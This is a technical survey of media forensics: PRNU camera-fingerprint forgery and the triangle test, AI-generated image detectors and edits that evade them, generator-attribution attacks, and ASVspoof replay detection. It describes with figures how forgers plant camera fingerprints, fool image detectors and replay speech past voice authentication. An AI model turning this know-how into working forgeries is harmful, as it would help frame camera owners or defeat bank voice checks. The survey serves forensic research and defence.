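Forgers can weaken the triangle test. Caldelli, Amerini and Novi (2011) describe ways to do this in *An analysis on attacker actions in fingerprint-copy attack in source camera identification*, as do Marra and Roli (2014) in *Attacking the triangle test in sensor-based camera identification*. Li, Luo and colleagues (2017) report the most detailed results in *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack*. Their method spreads the leftover noise more thinly, so that no stolen picture leaves a consistent trace across the whole forgery. When the forger's camera was the same model as the owner's, this cut the share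 of stolen pictures identified from 92% to 54% with 100 stolen pictures, and from 67% to 7% with 300. Nearly all the forgeries still matched the owner's camera.

The original pooled test worked better against these forgeries. With at least 200 stolen pictures, it detected up to 88% of them if the owner's candidates were exactly the pictures that the forger had used. If stolen pictures made up 40% of the candidates or less, it detected at most 53%. *Countering the pooled triangle test for PRNU-based camera identification* (Barni, Nakano-Miyatake and colleagues, 2018) then presented an attack designed specifically against pooling, which greatly reduced the test's accuracy. The paper also found that the result depends heavily on how many pictures the owner tests compared with how many the forger used.

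With 300 stolen pictures, Li and colleagues also reduced the detection rate of the test for two forgeries from over 98% to between 25% and 68%, depending on the forger's camera. The rate was lowest when that camera was the same model as the one being imitated. Forgeries made with one camera also share some of that camera's noise, and the researchers suspect that this noise is harder to detect when the two cameras process pictures alike.

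### What the owner needs

To run the test, the owner needs a fingerprint, some innocent photographs for calibration, and either some of the stolen pictures or a second forgery. The fingerprint is easy to make, since Goljan and colleagues got essentially the same results whether they used 15 photographs or 100. Finding the stolen pictures may be much harder. Quiring, Kirchner and Rieck (2019), in *On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints*, point out that the owner may have to search every picture they have ever made public. Even that search would miss pictures the forger took from a private message or a hacked account.

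A large public collection helps the forger because using more pictures makes the fingerprint more accurate and leaves less of each picture's noise in it. Goljan and colleagues consider the one-by-one test quite reliable below about 30 stolen pictures but probably unreliable above 200, and many people have posted more than that. A public collection helps the owner only if they can still find the pictures the forger took from it.

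Quiring and colleagues propose that a camera's owner keep some uncompressed photographs private. Pictures online are nearly always JPEGs, whose compression removes much of the fingerprint's finest detail. The owner can estimate that detail from the private photographs, while a forger working from public pictures cannot. The researchers gave a simulated forger 4,648 pictures from one Nikon camera. At a JPEG quality typical of photo-sharing sites, the forger could not produce a convincing match in the finest detail, however strongly they planted the copied fingerprint. With milder compression, a stronger copy sometimes passed this fine-detail check, but it also made the triangle test more effective. When copies were strong enough to begin passing, the triangle test identified more than half of the stolen pictures.

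This protects the owner only against forgeries presented as uncompressed originals. If the disputed picture is an ordinary JPEG, nobody would expect it to contain the fine detail.

The triangle test assumes that two genuine pictures from one camera share only PRNU, but two iPhone portraits may also share Apple's artificial background noise. They would then correlate more strongly than the formula predicts, and the test might mistake a genuine portrait for a forgery. The experiments by Goljan, Barni and Li and their colleagues all used conventional cameras, so they don't show whether this happens.

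### Planted fingerprints in generated pictures

The picture that receives the copied noise doesn't have to be a photograph. *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (Geradts, 2026) includes synthetic pictures among those a forger might use, and cites a 2025 study that transferred camera fingerprints to AI-generated images. A generated picture has no sensor fingerprint of its own for the forger to suppress, though it may contain a strong pattern from its generator.

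Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, released software that lets examiners test their own procedures against copied fingerprints. In 100 trials with simulated sensors, every forgery reached the usual match threshold of 60. The detector is a variant of the triangle test that multiplies together the three pairwise correlations among the suspicious picture and two candidate pictures. A randomly chosen forgery scored higher than a randomly chosen innocent picture 99.9% of the time. But a conventional cut-off of three standard deviations wrongly flagged 13% of the innocent pictures, so Geradts recommends setting the threshold from reference pictures.

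The test was easier than a real case in two ways. The forger used only ten stolen pictures, which leaves plenty of noise to detect. More seriously, the innocent pictures and the reference pictures came from a different camera. A genuine photograph from the owner's camera would also correlate with the candidates, because it shares their PRNU. The experiment therefore does not show that the software can distinguish a planted fingerprint from a real one, as a court would want.

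Geradts considers the main unsolved problem to be neural networks that learn to transfer camera traces. These networks do not have to average stolen residuals, so they may not leave the noise that the triangle test detects. In *SpoC*, Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues (2021) trained such a network to add a camera model's traces to generated images, and it fooled both camera-model identifiers and detectors of generated images. In *Neural noiseprint transfer*, Elliethy (2023) moved similar learned traces from a genuine picture to a forged one. Both methods imitate traces that point to a camera model, which are weaker evidence than traces that point to one person's phone.

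Forgers can also frame the maker of an image generator. Yao and Juarez (2025) tested 14 methods for identifying which model generated an image, and examined attacks that make the image appear to come from a different model. The University of Edinburgh warns in *Deepfake detection techniques vulnerable to attack, study finds* that this could implicate a company in harmful images its system didn't produce.

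Someone who changes only part of a photograph can keep its real fingerprint instead of copying one. In AI inpainting, a model fills in a selected area, but it usually re-encodes the whole picture, which destroys the PRNU everywhere. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that putting the original pixels back around the edited area restores their PRNU exactly. The resulting picture can match the camera that took the original, and a triangle test has no copied noise to detect because the fingerprint is real. An examiner would have to test the edited area separately, and a small area may contain too few pixels to show whether the fingerprint is missing.

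## Do detectors of generated images survive simulated camera noise?

Most detectors of AI-generated images only sort pictures into photographs and generated images, without comparing them with any particular camera. To pass as a photograph, a forged image therefore needs noise that resembles a camera's in general. Whether this noise fools a detector depends on what the detector measures.

### What the detectors measure

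Image generators usually start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it to full size, a step called upsampling. Upsampling computes several neighbouring pixels from the same few values, which leaves regular relations between them. Some detectors measure those relations directly. Others convert the picture into a frequency spectrum, where a repeating pattern shows up as peaks, much as the traces of demosaicing do in a photograph.

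Many current generators work on a compressed version of the picture. The final pixels come from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct pictures. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* shows how heavily some detectors depend on this last step. When the researchers passed real photographs through the autoencoder without generating anything, one frequency-based detector flagged 91% of them as fake. Replacing all the synthesised pixels in an edited picture with real ones changed the rate by only about one percentage point.

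The autoencoder leaves this trace partly because it removes noise. Its training largely rewards a small squared error, and the reconstruction with the smallest expected error is the average of all the pictures that fit the compressed version. Suppose that version records a grey wall of brightness 100 but not the random deviations of single pixels. Whether a pixel was really 97 or 103, the best guess is 100. In general, the variance of a pixel $x$, given the compressed version $z$, splits into two parts:

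$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[x\mid z]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(x\mid z)\big]$$

The reconstruction keeps the first part, which $z$ predicts, and loses the second, which contains most of the sensor noise. Newer autoencoders are also trained on measures that reward realistic texture, but the researchers found that these autoencoders still weaken the finest detail.

Some detectors therefore examine the noise residual. *RealHD* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures the residual's entropy, or irregularity. On the paper's own collection of images, this raised a standard network's accuracy from 85% to about 99%. But nearly nine tenths of those images were in a lossless format, which preserves noise far better than the JPEGs people usually share. *Aggregating Diverse Cue Experts for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a related test that cancels out the intensity of the light,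 so that a surface of one material should have one constant colour value. Noise makes that value vary, and it varies more in photographs than in generated images.

Other detectors use features that a large neural network learned for another purpose. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) lists several, including one built on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Another adds noise to a picture and measures how far the picture's representation in a pretrained network shifts, because the representations of generated images tend to shift further. When a detector uses learned features, it is often hard to tell which trace its score depends on.

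### Shot noise and read noise

Shot noise is the random variation in the number of photons that reach a pixel. The photon count follows a Poisson distribution, so its variance equals its mean. A pixel that receives 100 photons on average has a standard deviation of 10 photons, and one that receives 10,000 has a standard deviation of 100. The brighter pixel has more noise, but less relative to its signal. *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) calls shot noise a fundamental limit for ordinary light. Better electronics can reduce other kinds of noise but not shot noise.

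Read noise comes from the circuits that turn the pixel's charge into a number. It has the same strength at every brightness and, as *SNIC* (2025) points out, appears even in a completely dark picture. Together, the two give a straight line:

$$\sigma^2 = A + Bu$$

Here $u$ is the brightness, $A$ is the variance from read noise, and $Bu$ is the variance from shot noise. The line describes raw sensor data, but some phones alter even that. According to *SNIC*, the iPhone 11 Pro suppresses or changes the noise in raw files depending on the scene.

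The image signal processor then changes the relation. Demosaicing makes the noise in neighbouring pixels correlated. White balance multiplies each colour channel by its own factor, and multiplies the noise with it. *NeRF in the Dark* (2021) identifies tone mapping as the step that changes the distribution of the noise most. Its usual component is gamma correction, which spreads out the dark values and squeezes the bright ones together, because people see small differences better in the dark. A typical curve is $v = u^{1/2.2}$, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The curve multiplies small deviations by its slope, so the noise becomes

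$$\sigma_v \approx \frac{1}{2.2}\,u^{\frac{1}{2.2}-1}\,\sigma_u$$

Pure shot noise has $\sigma_u$ proportional to $u^{0.5}$, which makes $\sigma_v$ proportional to about $u^{-0.05}$. After gamma correction, shot noise is almost the same at every brightness. Read noise then tips the balance towards the dark areas. The following example assumes a sensor that saturates at 20,000 photons, with read noise equivalent to 10 photons:

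| | Dark pixel | Bright pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of photons | 100 | 10,000 |
| Noise in the raw data, in photons | 14 | 100 |
| Brightness in the finished picture, 0–255 | 23 | 186 |
| Noise in the finished picture, in levels | 1.5 | 0.85 |

The bright pixel is about seven times noisier than the dark one in the raw data, but the dark one is 1.7 times noisier in the finished picture. Measurements from a real camera roughly agree. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* shows that the noise of a Canon EOS 30D rises steadily with brightness in the raw data but no longer does after gamma correction. JPEG compression then lowers the noise.

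### Do generated images have a photograph's noise?

Two papers from 2026 give conflicting answers. *ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) states that the variance of the noise rises in proportion to brightness in real photographs but stays roughly constant in generated images. It illustrates this with a plot but gives no statistics.

Klier and Baier tested the relation between noise and brightness in *Boon or Bane*, using the ChatGPT, Firefly and phone pictures from their study of false camera matches. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if brighter pixels are always noisier and −1 if darker ones are. The average was about −0.5 for both the generated images and the phone photographs, although many pictures deviated from it.

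The papers therefore disagree about real photographs as well as generated ones. Zhao and colleagues' rule is correct for raw data, but in finished photographs dark areas can easily be noisier than bright ones, as in the example above. Gamma correction gives shot noise a roughly constant variance, so this alone would not show that an image is generated. If their plot compares raw photographs with finished generated images, the camera's processing could account for much of the difference. Generators train mainly on finished photographs, so any relation they learn between noise and brightness should be the one left by this processing.

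The correlation of −0.5 has problems too. *Boon or Bane* does not explain exactly how it measures the noise at a pixel, and the noise residual of an ordinary picture also contains texture. Skies and walls are often bright and smooth, while foliage and hair are dark and detailed. That alone could produce a negative correlation in any realistic picture, even one without sensor noise. The size of the correlation also suggests that texture contributes, because a picture made up half of pixels like the dark one in the table and half of pixels like the bright one would have a correlation of only about −0.3. Klier and Baier also take their result as a sign of multiplicative noise like a sensor's, but PRNU grows with brightness and would raise the correlation.

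The choice of generators may also matter. Zhao and colleagues mostly used older ones, such as BigGAN and early versions of Stable Diffusion, while Klier and Baier used ChatGPT 5 and Firefly Image 4. Newer generators may reproduce noise better. Compression could also create or hide a difference. Yu and colleagues criticise the real photographs in GenImage, one of Zhao and colleagues' main test collections, for visible compression artefacts.

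The difference between raw and finished data seems the most likely main explanation, because it also accounts for the disagreement about real photographs. Neither paper reports a fair test, which would measure noise only in featureless areas of finished pictures and use the same size and compression for photographs and generated images.

Generated images may contain too little noise, even if that noise varies correctly with brightness. *Aggregating Diverse Cue Experts for AI-Generated Image Detection* argues that sensor noise is so faint that ordinary training objectives do little to make a generator reproduce it. This would explain why detectors based on noise residuals can work well on uncompressed images, whichever paper is right about brightness.

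### What added noise and ordinary edits do

Zhao and colleagues added camera-like noise to generated pictures and report that each of four detectors missed, on average, more than half of them. Added noise can also hide a faint upsampling pattern, so this result does not prove that the detectors had been measuring noise. *REALIS* (2026), a test of detectors on degraded images, found that simulated shot noise harmed detection more than plain Gaussian noise or noise that multiplies the signal. Blur and JPEG compression also harmed detection more as they became stronger.

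In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone without forensic expertise could evade detectors using advice from the internet. Without feedback from any detector, they used a language model to turn advice from 220 public sources, including photography tutorials and forum posts, into 156 small image-editing programs. The programs perform ordinary operations, such as adjusting colours, resizing or imitating film grain. The researchers applied each program to 105 generated pictures, made from 21 prompts with five generators, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2.

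Four of the six detectors they tested are vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture, and the other two are conventional classifiers. The last three columns below give the share of pictures that passed as real after editing, counting only those that the detector had originally recognised as fake:

| Detector | Fakes recognised before editing, of 105 | Best operation | Average operation | Strongest of six standard methods |
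|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 101 | 46% | 3% | 7% |
| SIDA-13B | 99 | 25% | 5% | 12% |
| FakeShield | 64 | 47% | 12% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72 | 67% | 22% | 34% |
| Community Forensics | 48 | 96% | 22% | 42% |
| AIDE | 85 | 100% | 23% | 55% |

The last column comes closest to showing whether detectors survive simulated camera noise. The six standard methods, taken from earlier work, include simulated shot and read noise and simulated camera processing. Neither can have succeeded more often than the figure shown, so FakeVLM resisted each at least 93% of the time, while AIDE may have failed on up to 55% of the pictures. Some of the web-derived operations also imitate the effects of cameras or film, and operations of this type were the most successful against FakeVLM and SIDA-13B. One of them, which imitates printing and scanning in software rather than using a real print, succeeded 25%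 of the time against SIDA-13B but only 4% against FakeVLM. Other kinds of edit, such as changes in colour or size, worked best against the other four detectors, so their weakness is not limited to fake sensor noise.

The success rates overstate what a forger could expect from one attempt. For every picture and operation, a language model proposed five settings. The researchers discarded results that distorted the picture too much, then counted a success if the detector accepted any of the rest. A forger who can't see the detector's decisions would not know which version to use. If all five versions survived the distortion check, the 46% for FakeVLM would mean a success rate per attempt of between about 9%, if only one version worked on each successful picture, and 46%, if all five did.

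The researchers chose the best of 156 operations after seeing the results on the same pictures. It might do worse on new ones, especially for Community Forensics, where the figure is based on only 48 pictures. That detector had missed more than half of the fakes before anyone edited them.

Every detector classified at least one altered version as real for over 80% of the pictures when eight operations and their combinations were available. But this allowed up to 1,275 versions of each picture. Applying more operations in a row did not reliably help pictures pass as real, partly because one edit can undo another, as when blurring weakens noise that an earlier step added.

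The benchmark contains no genuine photographs, so it does not measure how often the detectors raise false alarms. A program that labelled every picture as fake would get a perfect score. FakeVLM's low average may reflect robust detection, a strong tendency to answer "fake", or both.

### Removing and forging a generator's traces

A forger can defeat a detector that recognises generator traces by removing those traces, without imitating a camera. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2026) measured how difficult this is for 14 methods that use such traces to identify the generator that made an image. They used 12 generators, all trained on the same collection of faces. A removal attack succeeds if a small change to the image makes the method name any wrong generator, while a forgery attack must make it name a specific one.

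The researchers compared attackers who had full access to a method with attackers who knew only which generators it covered. The second group could generate pictures with each of those generators, train a substitute classifier and hope that whatever deceived the substitute would also deceive the real method. Four of the methods show how much the results varied:

| What the method measures | Accuracy on unaltered images | Removal, full access | Removal, substitute | Forgery, full access | Forgery, substitute |
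|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned by a neural network | 98% | 100% | 78% | over 99% | 6% |
| How the spectrum falls off at high frequencies | 79% | 99% | over 99% | 26% | 26% |
| Noise residual | 67% | 100% | 10% | 98% | under 1% |
| Distance from real images in pixel values | 64% | 91% | 2% | 16% | 0% |

With full access, attackers could remove the trace more than 80% of the time for 11 of the 14 methods. Forgery was harder, and with a substitute it never succeeded more than 26% of the time. This makes sense because, with 12 generators to choose from, removal succeeds if the image is attributed to any of the 11 wrong ones, while forgery succeeds only if it is attributed to the one the attacker chose.

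The noise-residual method resisted attackers without inside access much better than the neural network did. Yao and Juarez suggest that the structure in a noise residual is hard to eliminate completely without knowing how the method extracts it. Mild blur, compression, resizing and added noise also failed to defeat the method at least 86% of the time. But it identified only two thirds of unaltered pictures correctly, and attackers with full access defeated it completely. None of the 14 methods was both consistently accurate and robust against all the attackers.

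These rates can't be read directly as rates of passing for a photograph, because a picture attributed to the wrong generator is still identified as generated. To evade a detector, the forger has to get the picture classified as a real photograph, which resembles forging the traces of one chosen source. But a detector has only two categories, so erasing the evidence that a picture was generated may be enough to get it classified as real. The experiments also used faces of only 256 by 256 pixels, far smaller than most pictures people share.

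### What retraining recovers

An obvious defence is to add simulated camera noise to generated images, label them as fake and retrain the detector on them. Neither *ISPCloak* nor *WildFakeToolBench* reports doing this, so neither shows how much accuracy it would recover. If the generated images carry the same noise as photographs, a noise-based detector cannot use that noise to tell them apart, even after retraining. It would have to rely on other traces, which would work only if enough of them remained detectable under the noise.

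Experiments with other alterations suggest that this is possible but reduces accuracy on clean images. Zhong and colleagues trained NPR, which detects the pixel relations that upsampling leaves, with and without altered copies of its training pictures. Without them, it was very accurate on clean images but extremely fragile when the pictures were compressed or blurred. Training on altered copies made it more robust but less accurate on clean images, because the detector relied less on the fine pattern that had made it so accurate.

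Adding noise during training can also improve a detector. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) describes a system that learns what noise to add so that the detector relies less on misleading shortcuts. It reached an average accuracy of 97.4% on one benchmark, about 7 percentage points above the previous best. In *Revealing the Implicit Noise-based Imprint of Generative Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added simulated generator noise to some real photographs and trained their detector to treat those photographs as fakes, so that it would recognise images from unfamiliar generators. Both methods help with ordinary generated images, but neither trains a detector on fakes disguised with camera noise.

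*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* reports a closer parallel, an experiment on inpainted pictures. Restoring the original pixels around the edited area removed the autoencoder trace that many detectors relied on, and the accuracy of two commercial services fell from over 90% to about 55%. When the researchers trained detectors on inpainted pictures both with and without the original pixels restored, accuracy improved by a small but statistically significant amount, but the restored pictures remained hard to detect. They attribute this to the detectors' design rather than a shortage of training data.

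## Can a system tell a live talker from a loudspeaker?

Replayed speech is a recording of a real person's voice, and it reaches a system through the system's own microphone. Neither the voice nor the microphone's marks reveal the replay, whereas a fake picture may lack the marks of a real camera. Detection software has to work out whether the sound came from a mouth or a loudspeaker.

This matters most for voice authentication, which researchers call automatic speaker verification. Some banks use it in place of a password. The system converts an utterance into numbers that describe the voice and compares them with numbers stored when the customer enrolled. A good recording of the customer gives nearly the same numbers. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test in which spliced recordings of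 spoken digits raised the share of false identity claims that the system accepted from 1% to 89% for male voices and from 5% to 100% for female voices.

### The ASVspoof challenges

A voice authentication system therefore needs a separate detector for fakes. The ASVspoof initiative began in 2013 to let researchers compare such detectors on the same data. The organisers publish genuine and fake recordings for training, then score each team's detector on further recordings without telling the teams which are fake.

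ASVspoof divides attacks into two classes. In physical access, the attacker plays a recording to the system's microphone (a presentation attack). In logical access, the attacker sends synthetic or converted speech straight into the system, for instance over a telephone line (an injection attack). The 2015 challenge covered only logical access and the 2017 challenge only replay, while the 2019 and 2021 challenges had separate contests for each class.

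For the 2017 challenge, the organisers used RedDots, a collection of short spoken phrases, as the genuine speech. Volunteers replayed the phrases in places such as an open lab and a balcony, and *Audio-replay attack detection countermeasures* (2017) reports 15 playback devices and 16 recorders. The challenge received 49 systems. *A Study on Replay Attack and Anti-Spoofing for Automatic Speaker Verification* (2017) found that the devices affected detection more than any other factor. The frequencies that best separated genuine from replayed speech varied greatly between devices, so a detector could easily learn to recognise a few loudspeakers and miss replays through others.

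### What a replay adds

If we ignore the direction of the sound for now, the earlier formula for recorded speech shrinks to the first line below, and a replay gives the second:

$$X_{\text{live}} = S\,R\,M + N$$

$$X_{\text{replay}} = (S\,R_1M_1 + N_1)\,L\,R_2\,M + N_2$$

Here $S$ is the speech, $R$ the effect of the room, $M$ the system's microphone and $N$ background noise. In the second line, the brackets contain the attacker's recording, with its own room, microphone and noise. The loudspeaker $L$ then plays that recording in a room whose effect is $R_2$.

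A replay contains the marks of a second microphone and the noise of the place where the attacker recorded the speech. The sound also reverberates twice, so it lasts longer and fades more slowly at first.

The loudspeaker changes the balance of frequencies, especially in the bass, which small loudspeakers reproduce poorly. It also adds distortion that the formula leaves out, because its cone does not move exactly in proportion to the signal. If the output is $x + 0.01x^2$, for example, a pure tone at 200 hertz also produces a faint tone at 400 hertz.

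All these marks depend on the attacker's equipment. If the attacker records close to the victim's mouth, the direct sound is much louder than the echoes and $R_1$ is close to 1. With a good microphone and loudspeaker, $M_1$ and $L$ are also close to 1. The second line then becomes almost the same as the first, and a detector with one microphone has very little to measure.

### Simulated rooms in 2019

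The 2017 recordings varied in so many ways at once that it was hard to tell what made a replay detectable. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), the paper that introduced the next challenge's data, says that a more thorough study of replay required a much more controlled setup. The organisers therefore took clean studio speech and simulated how it would sound in rooms of up to 20 square metres, with reverberation lasting from 0.05 to 1 second and the talker up to 1.5 metres from the microphone. For replays, they also varied the attacker's distance from the victim and the quality of the loudspeaker. The test used new rooms and devices from the same ranges as the training data, and none of the simulated recordings contained background noise.

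The organisers also hid some real replays in the test data and left them out of the rankings. They had recorded 26 speakers in three rooms, which gave 540 genuine utterances and 2,160 replays. Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ASVspoof 2019*, report the equal error rates on both kinds of data:

| Detector | Simulated replay | Real replay |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team, three neural networks combined | 0.39% | 30.74% |
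| Winning team, one network | 0.52% | 19.68% |
| Second-placed team, three networks combined | 0.54% | 20.02% |
| Organisers' first baseline | 11.04% | 12.73% |
| Organisers' second baseline | 13.54% | 29.44% |

At these error rates, the winning detector was about 255 times as likely to accept live speech as a replay in the simulation (a likelihood ratio of 255), but only about 2.3 times as likely with real replays. In practice the result could be worse, because an operator with only the simulated data could not have chosen the threshold that gives the 30.74% error rate.

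With 540 genuine utterances, chance could move an error rate by about 3 percentage points either way, and by more if errors tend to cluster by speaker. The first baseline's change from 11.04% to 12.73% is well within that margin, but the winning team's change is far outside it.

Simplicity alone does not explain why the first baseline coped better with real rooms, since the second is just as simple and its error rate more than doubled. Both use the same kind of statistical model of genuine and replayed spectra, but the first divides the spectrum more finely at low frequencies, while the second divides it evenly. The extra low-frequency detail may have helped, since loudspeakers often differ from mouths there, but the organisers did not test this.

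### Over-fitting or noise?

Nautsch and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The detectors may have over-fitted to the simulation by learning peculiarities that real replays lack. Or they may have learned real signs of replay that background noise hid in the real recordings. The organisers lean towards the second explanation because results on real recordings from the quieter rooms were closer to the simulated results.

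The winning team's results suggest over-fitting. Combining three networks lowered its error rate slightly on simulated replays but raised it by 11 percentage points on real ones. Noise could also have affected the two added networks more than the first, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, found a flaw in the simulated data. Simulated replays tended to end with a longer run of samples that were exactly zero, which explained why one of their networks did much better on the last four seconds of each recording than on the first four. Removing this silence from the test recordings raised the network's equal error rate from 5.98% to 19.8%. When they removed it from the training recordings too, the rate was 12.85%, so the network could find other signs of replay but had been relying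 heavily on the silence.

A microphone in a real room almost always picks up some noise, so it would rarely record a long run of exact zeros. A detector that relied on those zeros would fail on real recordings, and noise would appear to be the cause. Nobody has shown that the winning team's networks used this cue, but the simulated data did contain an easy shortcut unrelated to loudspeakers.

The simulation also contained genuine signs of replay. Detectors worked better in rooms with more reverberation, which Nautsch and colleagues attribute to the sound passing through the room twice. Researchers still use the data. *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 5.09% on the development set, but this is weak evidence of how well detection would work in real rooms.

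### Real rooms in 2021

In the 2021 challenge, teams had to train on the simulated data from 2019 and were tested on real recordings. The organisers used nine rooms, three types of microphone and six positions for the talker, which gave 162 combinations. They also trimmed long silences from the start and end of each recording.

Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ASVspoof 2021*, report that the best detector of replayed speech had an equal error rate of 24.25%, compared with 1.32% for the best detector of injected synthetic speech. The best baseline for replayed speech had a rate of 38.07%. It was an updated version of the baseline that had performed so well on real replays in 2019, but that success did not carry over to a larger and more varied test.

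The challenge ranked detectors by the expected cost of errors when a detector and a voice authentication system work together. For replay, the cost was

$$\text{cost} = 0.129 + 1.680\,P_{\text{reject genuine}} + 0.871\,P_{\text{accept replay}}$$

The first term comes from the authentication system's own mistakes, which no replay detector can prevent. The metric is 1 if the detector accepts everything, which is the same as having no detector, and a perfect detector would lower it to 0.129. The winner lowered it to 0.682, a little over a third of the possible reduction.

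The "live talker" in these tests was actually a high-quality loudspeaker playing clean studio speech. A detector had to distinguish speech played once through a loudspeaker from speech that someone had then recorded and played again. The 24.25% therefore does not measure how well a system can tell a mouth from a loudspeaker. Real talkers might make the task easier, because a mouth and a loudspeaker produce sound differently, or harder, because people move and vary their speech. In a longer paper also titled *ASVspoof 2021*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) list recordings of human talkers among the improvements that future challenges need.

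The analysis of the ten best systems fits the formula for replay well. Replays were harder to detect when the attacker had used a better microphone or loudspeaker, or had recorded closer to the talker. All three reduce the marks that the attacker's recording and playback leave. Detection improved when the genuine talker was closer to the system's microphone. Room size made no clear difference.

Liu and colleagues also removed the pauses from some recordings, and detection became notably worse. The detectors may have relied on the background noise and fading echoes in the pauses, where no speech covers them. They cannot have relied on the length of the pauses, because replaying a sound does not change it. The noise and echoes would be a legitimate sign of replay, unlike the runs of zeros in 2019, although an attacker could cut the pauses out.

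The organisers again hid an extra set of recordings in the test, this time simulated with the same software as in 2019 but with echoes and background noise measured in the real rooms. The detectors did even worse on these than on the real recordings, and four of the ten best were almost useless, with a cost above 0.99. Liu and colleagues suggest that the simulation lost some of the traces that real recording and playback leave.

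The detectors had trained on this program's output and still failed when the rooms and noise changed. That fits better with over-fitting to the clean, artificial conditions of 2019 than with simply having learned to recognise one program's output, which is unlikely. The teams had also received feedback on real recordings for six weeks before the final test, which may have led them to choose detectors that suited real recordings better than simulated ones.

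### Listening from several points

A smart speaker usually has several microphones, which together can measure how a source radiates sound in different directions. A single microphone cannot. A talker's voice spreads out from the mouth and around the head, while a loudspeaker sends sound out from a cone in a box, so their radiation patterns differ. An attacker can alter a recording's spectrum to compensate for the loudspeaker, but cannot easily change its radiation pattern.

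Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, measure how much the loudness at each frequency varies across a ring of microphones. In their model, sound $s$ reaches microphone $k$, at distance $d_k$, with strength

$$y_k = C e^{-\alpha d_k}s \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln y_k = \ln(Cs) - \alpha d_k$$

Since $\ln(Cs)$ is the same at every microphone, the standard deviation of $\ln y_k$ across the ring is $\alpha\sigma_d$, where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the distances. If the talker is far away and the ring has a radius of 5 centimetres and at least three evenly spaced microphones, $\sigma_d$ is about 3.5 centimetres whichever way the device faces. With two microphones, it ranges from 0 to 5 centimetres as the device turns, so a ring should give steadier measurements than a pair.

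It does not explain why the measurement would reveal a loudspeaker, since the same subtraction also removes $s$. Meng and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the absorption $\alpha$ depend on the sound itself. In ordinary acoustics, absorption depends on the frequency and the air, not on whether the sound comes from a mouth or a loudspeaker. If the method works, it is more likely because the source radiates unevenly, which their model leaves out.

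They report 99.84% accuracy on their own recordings, which cover 14 playback devices. On part of an independent dataset, ReMASC, accuracy was 97.78%, compared with 84.37% for the best earlier method they tested. But 83% of the recordings in the full ReMASC dataset are replays, so a program that always answered "replay" would be right 83% of the time.

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2019) built the *ReMASC* dataset to test detectors under the conditions in which people use voice assistants. Fifty people spoke commands on an outdoor plaza, in a quiet study room, in a lounge with music and television playing, and in a moving vehicle. Four microphone arrays, with two to seven microphones each, recorded them from up to 6 metres away. The researchers then replayed the commands through portable speakers, headphones, an iPod and the vehicle's own audio system. The dataset contains 9,240 genuine recordings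 and 45,472 replays.

The 2017 challenge's baseline detector, which uses one microphone, was trained on the 2017 data. It had an equal error rate of 23.9% on that challenge's own test and between 39.6% and 49.0% in the four ReMASC environments. Guessing gives 50%, so in some of those environments the detector was little better than guessing.

### New rooms

Neri and Virtanen (2026), in *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps*, turn each recording into a picture of where the sound comes from. Sound from the side reaches one microphone slightly before the next, by about 0.15 milliseconds if they are 5 centimetres apart. For each possible direction $\theta$, software undoes the delays $\tau_m$ that sound from that direction would have, adds the signals from all the microphones, and measures the power:

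$$P(f,\theta) = \Big|\sum_m X_m(f)\,e^{2\pi i f\tau_m(\theta)}\Big|^2$$

The signals reinforce one another if the sound came from that direction and partly cancel otherwise. The software repeats this for 91 horizontal and 41 vertical angles in several frequency bands, and a very small neural network classifies the resulting maps.

*Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection using an Adaptive Learnable Beamformer* (Neri and Virtanen, 2025) describes an earlier detector that learns how to combine the signals from several microphones. With a six-microphone array, its equal error rate was 10.4%. The rate rose to 19.5% when the detector received six copies of one microphone's signal, which shows that it was using differences between the microphones. With a two-microphone array, the same change made almost no difference (5.2% and 5.5%), so the detector must have relied mostly on the sound's spectrum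 and timing.

The harder test uses an environment that was left out of the training data. The table gives equal error rates in per cent. "Known" environments were in the training data, and "new" ones were not. The detector in the last row was trained only on simulated recordings.

| Detector | Outdoors | Quiet room | Lounge | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-microphone baseline, known | 13.5 | 17.4 | 21.3 | 22.1 |
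| Acoustic maps, known | 13.9 | 19.2 | 11.9 | 21.7 |
| Learned combination, known | 8.1 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 14.0 |
| One-microphone baseline, new | 19.9 | 39.9 | 34.6 | 48.9 |
| Acoustic maps, new | 27.1 | 41.6 | 28.3 | 43.2 |
| Learned combination, new | 13.8 | 20.3 | 15.1 | 24.2 |
| Learned combination, simulated training | 53.6 | 53.6 | 35.6 | 49.3 |

In new environments, the acoustic maps did better than the one-microphone baseline in two cases and worse in the other two, possibly in part because the maps mainly show where a sound comes from. When Neri and Virtanen averaged the maps from one array in the lounge, genuine and replayed speech looked similar because both came from roughly straight ahead. Averaging could hide differences between individual recordings, though.

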